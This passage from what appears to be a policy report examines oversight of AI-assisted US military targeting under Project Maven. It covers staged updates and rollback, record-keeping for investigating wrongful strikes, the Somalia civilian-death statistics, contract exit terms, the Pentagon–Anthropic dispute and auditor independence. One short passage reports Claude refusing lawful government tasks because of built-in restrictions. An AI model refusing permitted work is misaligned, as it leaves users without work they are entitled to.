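A version that passes testing is released in stages, starting with a few targeting teams. Logistics staff would be a safer first group, but their experience would reveal little about how the version performs in targeting.

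Suppose a command handles 340 targets a day, and an undetected fault in a new version doubles the error rate from 2 to 4 percent. If the new version handles every target and the team checks 30 a day, about 200 extra wrong targets will go forward to human review by the time the team has checked 900. If the new version handles only 5 percent of targets and the team checks all 17 of them each day, reaching 900 takes 53 days, but there will be only about 18 extra wrong targets. The number is lower because the release is small enough for the team to check every target the new version produces.

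**Monitoring.** Accuracy can also fall without an update, as it did when Maven's models were used on snowy terrain in Ukraine. Ground truth may take weeks to arrive, so the command also needs indicators it can check the same day, such as a sudden change in the number of alerts, the average confidence score, or the share of images from an unfamiliar sensor. None of these proves that errors have increased, but each is a reason to check more outputs.

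Regular statistical tests also raise false alarms. A weekly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one in a year, even if nothing changes. If staff learn to ignore the alarms, they will miss a real one. The command can set a stricter limit for each weekly test or use a method designed for repeated testing. It should choose between them before monitoring begins.

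The command should decide in advance which results will make it roll back to the previous version, and give one named officer outside the supplier the authority to order the rollback at any hour. It must keep the old version ready to run with its own models, thresholds, instructions and matching rules, because restoring only the models may produce an untested combination. Staff should rehearse and time the rollback during an exercise.

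Restoring the old software does not remove the targets that the faulty version has already nominated. The platform needs to record which version contributed to each nomination, so that staff can find those targets, suspend the ones still awaiting a strike, and check them again.

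## Finding out what went wrong after a strike

An investigator looking into a strike that killed the wrong people needs the same records a command uses to withdraw targets nominated by a faulty version of the platform. US forces may not even have records that would establish whether AI was involved.

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's computer vision had helped to identify them. One strike, at Al Qaim in Iraq, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later acknowledged his death. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, reports that a military spokesperson first told journalists there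 was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the strike. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

If strike records don't show whether AI was used, an investigator will find "no indication" of it every time. The case also doesn't show that software picked the wrong target, because the car may have been the right one. If it was, an investigator would ask why nobody saw the man beside it.

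Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are mainly meant to determine whether civilians were harmed. But the policy in force since December 2023 also requires commands to identify the causes and archive accurate data as far as practicable, according to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025). The unit involved at Al Qaim interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site.

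The Pentagon has since weakened its record-keeping. The Department of War Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had stopped funding the data platform for its civilian-harm programme and might no longer comply with the policy. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant.

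### The records to keep

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Version of every model, with its threshold, instructions and matching rules | Which software to rerun |
| Inputs, as they stood at the time | Whether the data were already wrong |
| Scores, including those below the threshold | How close the software came to another result |
| Alternatives shown and alternatives discarded | Whether the user had a real choice |
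| Edits, with the earlier wording and the editor's name | Whether somebody added an error or removed a warning |
| Time on screen and sources opened | The most time a reviewer could have spent on the evidence |
| Approvals, with the time and the strike rules then in force | Who decided, and under what authority |

The log has to hold copies of the inputs, because a link to a database leads only to the current version of a record. After a wrong strike, somebody will probably correct the record that caused it, and an investigator who follows the link will then find nothing wrong. The time a folder was open on screen is only an upper limit on how long the reviewer spent reading it, since the reviewer may have left it open while doing something else.

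Each strike record should also state whether AI contributed to detection, ranking or summaries, or that this is unknown. This should be feasible, since the NGA's then director said in 2025 that the agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. Commands need to keep the records for a long time, because deleting logs after a year or two would defeat many inquiries. In 2024, for example, US Africa Command assigned an officer to look into a report about a 2018 air strike.

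### Tracing the fault

The command should start preserving records at the first plausible report of harm, whoever makes it. If it waits until it has confirmed the harm, routine deletion may already have removed the logs. An officer outside the unit should suspend deletion and copy the logs, source data and software to storage that the unit cannot alter.

**The investigator reconstructs what each person saw at each decision.** This means checking that the systems' clocks agree, building a timeline from the logs, and reproducing each person's screen. It is best to interview those people separately, before they see the reconstruction, because it could change what they remember. The investigator also builds a separate timeline of what was really there, using evidence from the ground such as survivors' accounts and photographs.

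Investigators can test their reconstruction of events by rerunning the same software version on the same data. If the result matches the log, the reconstruction is probably complete. If it doesn't, an input or setting is missing, or the software's output varies between runs. When a language model wrote the summary an officer relied on, the saved copy is the evidence of what the officer read. Rerunning the model can show only how often it makes a similar mistake.

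Investigators should rerun the assessment with suspected errors removed, first one at a time and then in combination. In an invented example, the shed on the edge of town turns out to have been a clinic. The platform scored it 0.82, above the 0.70 threshold for nomination. The score falls to 0.74 without the 2014 depot record and to 0.75 without the ally's duplicate report. Neither change alone would have prevented the nomination, so a hasty investigator might dismiss both errors. With both removed, the score falls to 0.61 and the shed would not have been nominated.

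The original reviewers already know how the strike turned out, so they can't repeat their decision under the same conditions, but other reviewers can receive the same file mixed in with ordinary ones. Suppose 16 of 20 reviewers approve the shed as a target on the original screen, but only 5 of another 20 do when the screen shows that the depot report dates from 2014. In that case, the original reviewer made a mistake that most colleagues would have made, and it is better to fix the display.

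**Assign the fault.** The last step is to decide which parts of the process failed.

| Fault | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Data | The software and the staff correctly used a record that was wrong |
| Model | The output was wrong although the inputs were right |
| Interface | The system held the warning, but the user's screen did not show it |
| Reviewer | The screen showed the problem, and most other reviewers catch it |
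| Commander | The commander approved the strike despite a known problem, or set a pace that made checking impossible |
| Weapon | It hit something other than the approved aim point |

Several rows can apply to one strike. This may be true of the Minab strike, where an outdated record passed through both software and people. For each fault, the investigator should state whether the strike would probably have gone ahead without it.

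### The van at Barisha

On 26 October 2019 US special forces raided the Syrian hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, was going home from an olive press through the nearby village of Barisha. He was in a van with two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. US aircraft hit the van, then fired again at the men as they fled. Both cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand and later part of that arm, and his left hand was badly injured.

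Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that most US surveillance was aimed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

The military maintained that the men were combatants, and the general in charge said that the van had "displayed hostile intent". NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) checks that claim against a redacted copy of the Pentagon's 2020 assessment, which NPR sued to obtain. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just engaged combatants. It turned towards the compound, with troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres before anyone tried to ward it off. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20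 metres in front of it, and then the van was hit. At 15 miles per hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to drive the 165 metres before the warning, and the driver would then have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van carried weapons, but the assessment could not establish what had exploded. An official withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. The analyst recommended a top-secret annex explaining why the men counted as combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it. The military questioned the survivor's account but apparently never contacted him.

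The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim in 2020 and reopened the case after NPR's reporting. By August 2024 Central Command was "nearing the end" of a second review, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released that review's results. Barakat's lawyers had sent the Pentagon receipts showing that he had transported olives in the days before the strike. On the public evidence, his account is stronger than the Pentagon's.

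If Maven detected this van, a tester would count the detection as correct, because a vehicle was there, and include it in the model's recall. The mistake was the troops' judgement that the people inside were hostile, which they inferred from the van's direction, its failure to stop and an apparent explosion. Nothing public suggests that the software made that judgement.

The detection may still have contributed to the deaths. Without it, the van might have passed unnoticed, or troops might have seen it later, at closer range, and fired anyway. The logs could show when Maven raised the alert, whether the screen displayed "vehicle" or something more threatening, and whether the alert made the troops look. They could also confirm that the vehicle in Manson's account was Barakat's van. NPR's account of the Pentagon file does not mention Maven.

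Ryan Goodman, a former Pentagon legal adviser, pointed out that the assessment concentrated on whether troops acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly examine whether they were mistaken. An investigation needs to answer both questions, because troops can act reasonably on a mistaken belief, and the error still needs correcting before the next raid.

### Somalia before and after Maven

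Single cases cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. A November 2026 study by Shabibi for Airwars and The Intercept compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the study's counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

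| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

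The increase per strike could be due to chance. If the shares in the last row stand for about 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153, then even with no real change, a difference that large would appear roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable because a few attacks can account for most of the total. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians worldwide in 2025 (Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn, *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, 2026), and more than 140 of them died in two attacks in Yemen (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026).

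The rates also depend on the start date. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* lists up to five civilian deaths on 6 December 2017, in what was thought to be an American strike, though the US denied striking the area that day. If Airwars had placed such a strike, with five deaths, in the second period, moving it to the first would change the rates to 0.46 and 0.49 and close most of the gap.

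Even a large and certain increase would not show that Maven caused it, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". For most of Obama's presidency, US forces could target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that Trump's directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member. The administration also loosened the requirement that forces be nearly certain no civilians would be harmed, and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes.

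Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) quotes a count of 17 strikes in just over five months of 2017, compared with 29 in more than seven years under Obama. The study's "before" period therefore mixes months under strict rules with months under loose ones.

Not all the strikes after December 2017 were made with Maven. According to a Lawfare review of Manson's book, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified. If only a minority of strikes used it, any effect, good or bad, would be heavily diluted in the averages.

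The result also depends on who counts. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites the think tank New America, which counted only 2 to 18 civilian casualties since 2017. Official figures were even lower but are hard to trust. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, Africa Command said it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, as The Intercept (2019) reported.

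Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that secrecy makes AI's role nearly impossible to establish. The study is good evidence that reported civilian deaths rose as the air campaign grew, but weak evidence for or against AI having played a part.

### Data for a better estimate

The most useful addition would be to record, before each strike, whether and how AI contributed. Researchers could then compare strikes with and without AI in the same month, under the same rules, against similar targets and with similar weapons. The people assessing the harm should not know which strikes used AI, and they should use evidence from the ground as well as aerial video.

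Commanders might still use AI mainly for harder targets, which would make it look more dangerous than it is, or for easier ones, which would make it look safer. Introducing a new function to some targeting teams before others, in random order, would largely remove this problem without taking away a tool that any team already relies on.

The comparison also needs many strikes. Suppose 20 percent of strikes without AI harm civilians. With the same 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent chance of detection as in the tests of software updates, researchers would need about 160 strikes in each group to detect a fall to 10 percent, and about 710 to detect a fall to 15 percent. The study of Somalia, with 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other, was too small to reliably detect even a fall by half.

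Researchers should report total deaths as well as deaths per strike. With 153 strikes instead of 64, deaths per strike in Somalia would have had to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 to keep the total at 25. Some of the extra strikes may have prevented attacks that would have killed more people, but a commander who claims this would need separate evidence for it.

### Claims that AI protects civilians

When asked about the Somalia findings, a Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was "critical to" the protection of civilians in war. It could plausibly help, for example by spotting a bystander whom a tired analyst misses or flagging a school near the aim point. But the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no count of strikes or deaths, so it is even weaker evidence for that claim than the Somalia figures are for the opposite one.

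The war with Iran is unlikely to provide the missing comparison between strikes with and without Maven's support. Hudson, in a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes there. If that is right, too few strikes were made without it for a useful comparison. Comparing the war with an earlier one would have the same weakness as the Somalia comparison, because the enemy, the rules and the weapons all differed.

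Official totals are no better as evidence. The Pentagon acknowledged two civilian deaths in 2024 and 153 in 2025, while use of Maven was growing, but two attacks account for most of the 2025 total, so it would be wrong to blame the software for the rise. It would also be wrong to credit the software if the total now falls, because a military that investigates fewer strikes will acknowledge fewer deaths. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

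A supplier that believes its software saves lives could start by asking the command to count the strikes it cancelled because of a software warning, which is simpler than a full comparison. Investigators would then check a random sample of those sites to see how many warnings were right. They should separate the targets people found from those the software nominated, because a warning about the software's own bad nomination only prevents harm that the software would have helped to cause.

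## Contract terms that let a government test and leave its supplier

Investigators need the software's logs to find out how often its warnings prevented wrong strikes, and a government can be sure of getting them only if its contract requires the supplier to provide them. It also needs contract terms to be sure of access to old model versions, the right to run unannounced tests, and notice of updates. A government that cannot realistically leave its supplier has little power to enforce those terms.

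### How a buyer becomes dependent

The shared data model is the hardest part of the platform to replace. A government may own every record in the platform, as the Pentagon does in the Maven Smart System, and still be unable to use them elsewhere. Their value lies largely in the links between records, the rules for matching them and the history of who changed what. If only the supplier's software can read these, a tester cannot load the same data into a rival product for comparison, or check independently why the software linked an intercept to a particular building.

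Supplier engineers who work inside a unit fix problems quickly, and soldiers often value them for it. But an engineer who quietly adjusts a threshold may leave no record that the software had been wrong. If the same engineer helps users during an operational test, the results will reflect that help as well as the software's performance. The command should run at least one exercise without supplier staff. This matters for the Maven Smart System because a contractor operates it.

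Staff also build their routines around one product. Maven has replaced several earlier systems. Once a command has switched those off, it has no fallback, and testers can no longer compare the new platform with the old tools.

When a platform uses a language model, the government may have a contract with the platform's supplier, which has its own contract with the model's developer. A tester with full rights against the supplier may have none against the developer, and may not be told when the model changes. The government's contract should therefore require the supplier to obtain the same rights from every company whose models it uses.

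### The clauses to demand

| Clause | What it should cover | How to check that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and model versions | All logs, scores, thresholds and instructions, and a working copy of every old version | Rerun a past day on the version used that day |
| Testing and publication | Tests at any time, by people the government chooses, with no supplier consent needed to run or publish them | Run an unannounced test |
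| Data export | Records with their links, dates, origins and approvals, in an open format | Load a sample into another product |
| Notice of updates | Every change that could alter what users see | Compare the notices with the change log |
| Data quality | A named organisation responsible for each check | Plant an outdated record in a training copy and see who catches it |
| Exit trial | A regular attempt to move one team to other software | Measure the time and the errors |

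Suppliers can reasonably object to the publication clause, since a test report can reveal trade secrets or help an enemy fool a model. The contract could give the supplier 15 days to identify secrets and factual mistakes. Without a time limit, a supplier could block an unfavourable report by continuing to comment on it. The contract could also give the supplier the right to publish a reply, but officials would still decide what to classify and when to publish the report.

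The notice period for updates should depend on how long the command needs to test them. A week's notice is too short for a team that needs a month of checks to detect a doubling of the error rate. Urgent security fixes can be installed sooner if the supplier keeps them separate from changes to models.

After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. That position is reasonable if someone else is responsible for it. A contract could make the intelligence agency responsible for the accuracy of a record, the command for reviewing it before a strike, and the supplier for displaying every date and warning that came with it. The supplier would then not be at fault for a ten-year-old record unless its software hid the record's age.

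An export in an open format can still be unusable if the old and new systems define its fields differently. For example, one system may use "date" for when somebody observed a building and another for when a clerk entered the record. Shared definitions would help. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a Pentagon-wide Data Ontology Governance Working Group, which section 1504 of that law establishes to make data easier to exchange. Section 1533 requires a separate team to write standards for assessing AI models, including their performance and testing. Neither section would by itself oblige a supplier to hand over its matching rules, so buyers still need the export clause.

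A government can seek such terms when it negotiates a large agreement. In July 2025 the Army signed a $10 billion framework that merged 75 Palantir contracts, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, published by the technology site 3DTested. A buyer that merges its contracts can negotiate test rights for all of them at once, but if it negotiates badly, the weak terms will apply to every programme.

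### The exit trial

A command can easily test a supplier's promise that customers can leave at any time by exporting one targeting team's data and trying to get the team working on other software. The durations below are invented.

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Export the data and load it | 15 |
| Rebuild 40 functions, with four engineers taking three days for each | 30 |
| Check 900 outputs at 30 a day | 30 |
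| Train the users | 10 |
| Total | 85 |

Preparing a tested replacement would take 17 weeks. If the contract lets the supplier withdraw with 60 days' notice, the command would spend about two months without a tested platform. To avoid that gap, it would need a longer notice period, more engineers or a second product already in service.

The count should stop only when the team catches seeded errors as well as it did before the move. Otherwise the easiest way to switch quickly is to skip the testing. Testers should also count the records and links lost in the move. If 980 of 1,000 target records arrive but only 700 still have their links to the original reports, reviewers will be unable to trace almost a third of the targets.

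Building a platform from several companies' parts makes each part easier to replace, but it also creates more connections to secure. The Army's memo on its NGC2 prototype shows how badly access controls can fail in such a system.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace a supplier's model during a war. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

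In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

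Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not give in by 27 February, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. The court later noted that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with declaring it a supply-chain risk.

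Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws meant to keep saboteurs out of government systems. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

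Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over one law and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the other. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and objects only to the use of a sabotage law against the company. The California court provisionally blocked the first designation on 26 March. The Washington court declined to suspend the second on 8 April. It weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

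The final rulings also differed. On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the first law. Her order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the two cases concern different laws, the California ruling did not end the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude.

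On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon does not have to buy Claude again.

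According to the California order, a Claude model is static once the Pentagon deploys it. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or shut the model down, and can change it only by supplying a new one. The Pentagon and the cloud companies evaluate each new model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. The government's file did not explain why this testing would miss the hidden biases and loss of accuracy that Michael feared.

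At the Washington hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a fair description of the replacements too. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

### How long it took to replace Claude

In March, 3DTested reported that unnamed analysts expected the removal of Claude from classified networks to take up to 18 months. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days, from 5 March to 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". In *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 정 (2026) summarises in Korean a BBC report that the Pentagon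 had stopped using Claude altogether by 5 October. The article says the removal was about two months late because Claude was in so many systems, although 5 October was only five weeks after the planned date at the end of August.

The switch from Claude therefore took about seven months at most. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. These are opinions about convenience and speed. Neither man gave error rates for summaries or target checks before and after the change, so it is unclear whether the replacements are as accurate as Claude.

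The Pentagon now wants several AI models, which would make it easier to drop any one of them, provided each has its own test results. But it changed models inside Maven while Palantir's data model and workflows stayed in place. Replacing those would be a much larger job, and the experience with Claude is little guide to how long it would take.

### A safeguard or a private veto

A supplier may know better than its customer where its model fails, which is the argument for letting it set limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "edge cases, and failure modes". Such limits are much like the maximum load set by an aircraft maker, which few air forces would regard as a veto over how they use the aircraft.

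But the two limits were weak safeguards. Anthropic could not enforce them, because it could neither see nor stop the military's use of Claude. They also did not restrict most targeting work. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not obviously cover a summary that helps a person approve the wrong building as a target, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in one operation that an executive had asked about.

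Critics of the limits worry about who decides in an emergency. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) responds to the California decision. In it, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If so, this arrangement was unworkable, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

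A model can also refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company making a decision. The Washington court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. Testers can measure how often this happens by giving the model a representative sample of lawful tasks and counting its refusals.

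The veto argument is stronger for future models than for the one already deployed, because a supplier that cannot switch off today's model can still withhold the next one, and the old one will fall behind. The remedy is a long notice period and a second supplier, which the Pentagon lacked. If a country wants limits to apply whoever supplies the software, they should be set in law, because a customer can escape a contractual limit by changing supplier, as the Pentagon did.

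The contract should require the supplier to hand over the test evidence behind the limits, whoever sets them, so that the government can check whether the model fails as described. Suppliers also need to be able to report such failures without being punished. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other suppliers draw the same conclusion, they may be slower to admit that a model is unfit for a task, and testers would then lose some of their best leads on where models fail.

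### Buyers outside the United States

A foreign or allied buyer depends on the supplier's government as well as on the supplier. NATO, for example, acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to 3DTested. In a single day, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, for reasons unrelated to any ally's test results. An ally whose platform used the same model could have been forced to switch too, and would have needed its own regression set and testers to check whether the new model was as good.

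A government that buys from a foreign supplier should ask who can log in to its system, which country's courts can order the supplier to disclose data, and whether the platform keeps working if the supplier withdraws its staff. It can test the last point by disconnecting a training copy from all outside services for a week. Using a domestic supplier removes the risk from a foreign government but doesn't solve the problems of proprietary matching rules or missing logs, so the buyer still needs the same clauses and exit trial.

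## Choosing an independent auditor and planning the audit

A contract can give a government the right to test its platform at any time, but someone still has to do the testing. The office that bought the software is not independent, and no other American body is fully independent, so anyone organising an audit has to combine several bodies.

### Tests of independence

Almost everyone who examines military software claims to be independent. An outsider can check the claim by asking five questions and requesting the documents that answer them.

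| Question | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints, pays and can dismiss the auditor? | Appointment letter, budget, contract | The programme office can end the work |
| Who sets the scope? | The audit plan and its earlier drafts | The command removed a type of target |
| Who controls access? | A dated log of requests and refusals | The command's staff choose which files the auditor sees |
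| Who can edit the report? | Every draft, with each change and who asked for it | A finding disappears without a reason |
| Who must act on it? | The law or order that requires a reply | Nobody has a deadline |

The auditor's access to records should be checked most closely, because an auditor who passes every other test can still reach the wrong conclusion from incomplete files. In 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosion killed at least 70 people. The Dutch government later appointed an outside commission, which reported in January 2025. Soon afterwards the defence ministry found video of the strike that it had believed lost. Karlshoej-Pedersen, Lewis and Dorsey (2025) include a chapter on what Britain could learn from the case. One lesson for an auditor is to search the archives directly rather than accept a ministry's word that a record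 no longer exists.

On the fourth question, a command should still be able to correct factual mistakes in a draft, provided the auditor keeps every version. The Army's test command failed to do this with its withdrawn 2012 report on Palantir.

### Auditors inside the US government

The obvious first candidate is DOT&E, the office that oversees the Pentagon's operational tests. Congress created it in 1983, partly because of failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Two years later, after more realistic tests, the defence secretary cancelled the gun. The secretary still makes such decisions, using evidence that the testers supply.

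The director reports to both the secretary and Congress, but the secretary can shrink the office. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 civilian posts to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that 106 of the 126 were filled. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and the change would save $300 million a year. The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about two to almost six, not counting military staff.

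Those who remained told Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staffing has since partly recovered, according to Scanlon's Defense News article *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Another weakness is that the office may never look at a given system. Scanlon reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes.

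By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and the lawmakers argue that the public should have it too. The Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a way to save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

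The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA have already examined part of Maven. MeriTalk reported that they set out to assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of the department. They finished in February 2026. The report is classified, and the Department of War OIG lists no redacted version. Its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* shows a single recommendation, which is also classified and still open. In June the office announced a follow-up, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

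Auditors with the necessary security clearances can get access to Maven. But outsiders have learned nothing about their findings, and the audit's stated objective concerned the NGA's work with Maven, not how often strikes hit the right target. Some related work can be made public, as the DoD OIG (2024) showed by publishing a redacted evaluation of the Pentagon's AI office.

By law, inspectors general have access to any people and material they consider necessary. At the Pentagon, however, the defence secretary can block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, though he must then give Congress his reasons. An audit of targeting needs both kinds of material, so the secretary could block it.

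Inspectors general also have little protection against dismissal. President Trump dismissed 17 of them on 24 January 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", Government Executive (2025) reported. The Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, was among those dismissed and sued with seven others. Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress and specific reasons. She refused to reinstate them because he could lawfully remove them again after 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which lists the case as ongoing.

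Replacing Storch took nearly a year, and Just Security writes that his successor's earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about the independence of the inspector general's office. The office can still publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026 the Department of War Inspector General reported that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm. But The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, and the inspector general could only mark the recommendation as unresolved.

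GAO is better protected because its head serves a single 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But agencies can refuse to cooperate. When GAO reviewed six agencies' safeguards for data used by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), agencies withheld records and two disputed its authority to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). GAO could not establish the full extent of the DOGE team's access to the agencies' systems. It should expect even more resistance to requests for target folders.

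GAO also cannot force anyone to act on its recommendations. It made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025, and the Pentagon fully accepted seven. Eight months later, the Pentagon had addressed none of them, according to the lawmakers' letter.

### Foreign, private and outside bodies

Some countries have permanent bodies whose staff can enter intelligence agencies and read their files. These bodies are a model for auditing targeting, although their work so far has mostly concerned surveillance rather than targeting.

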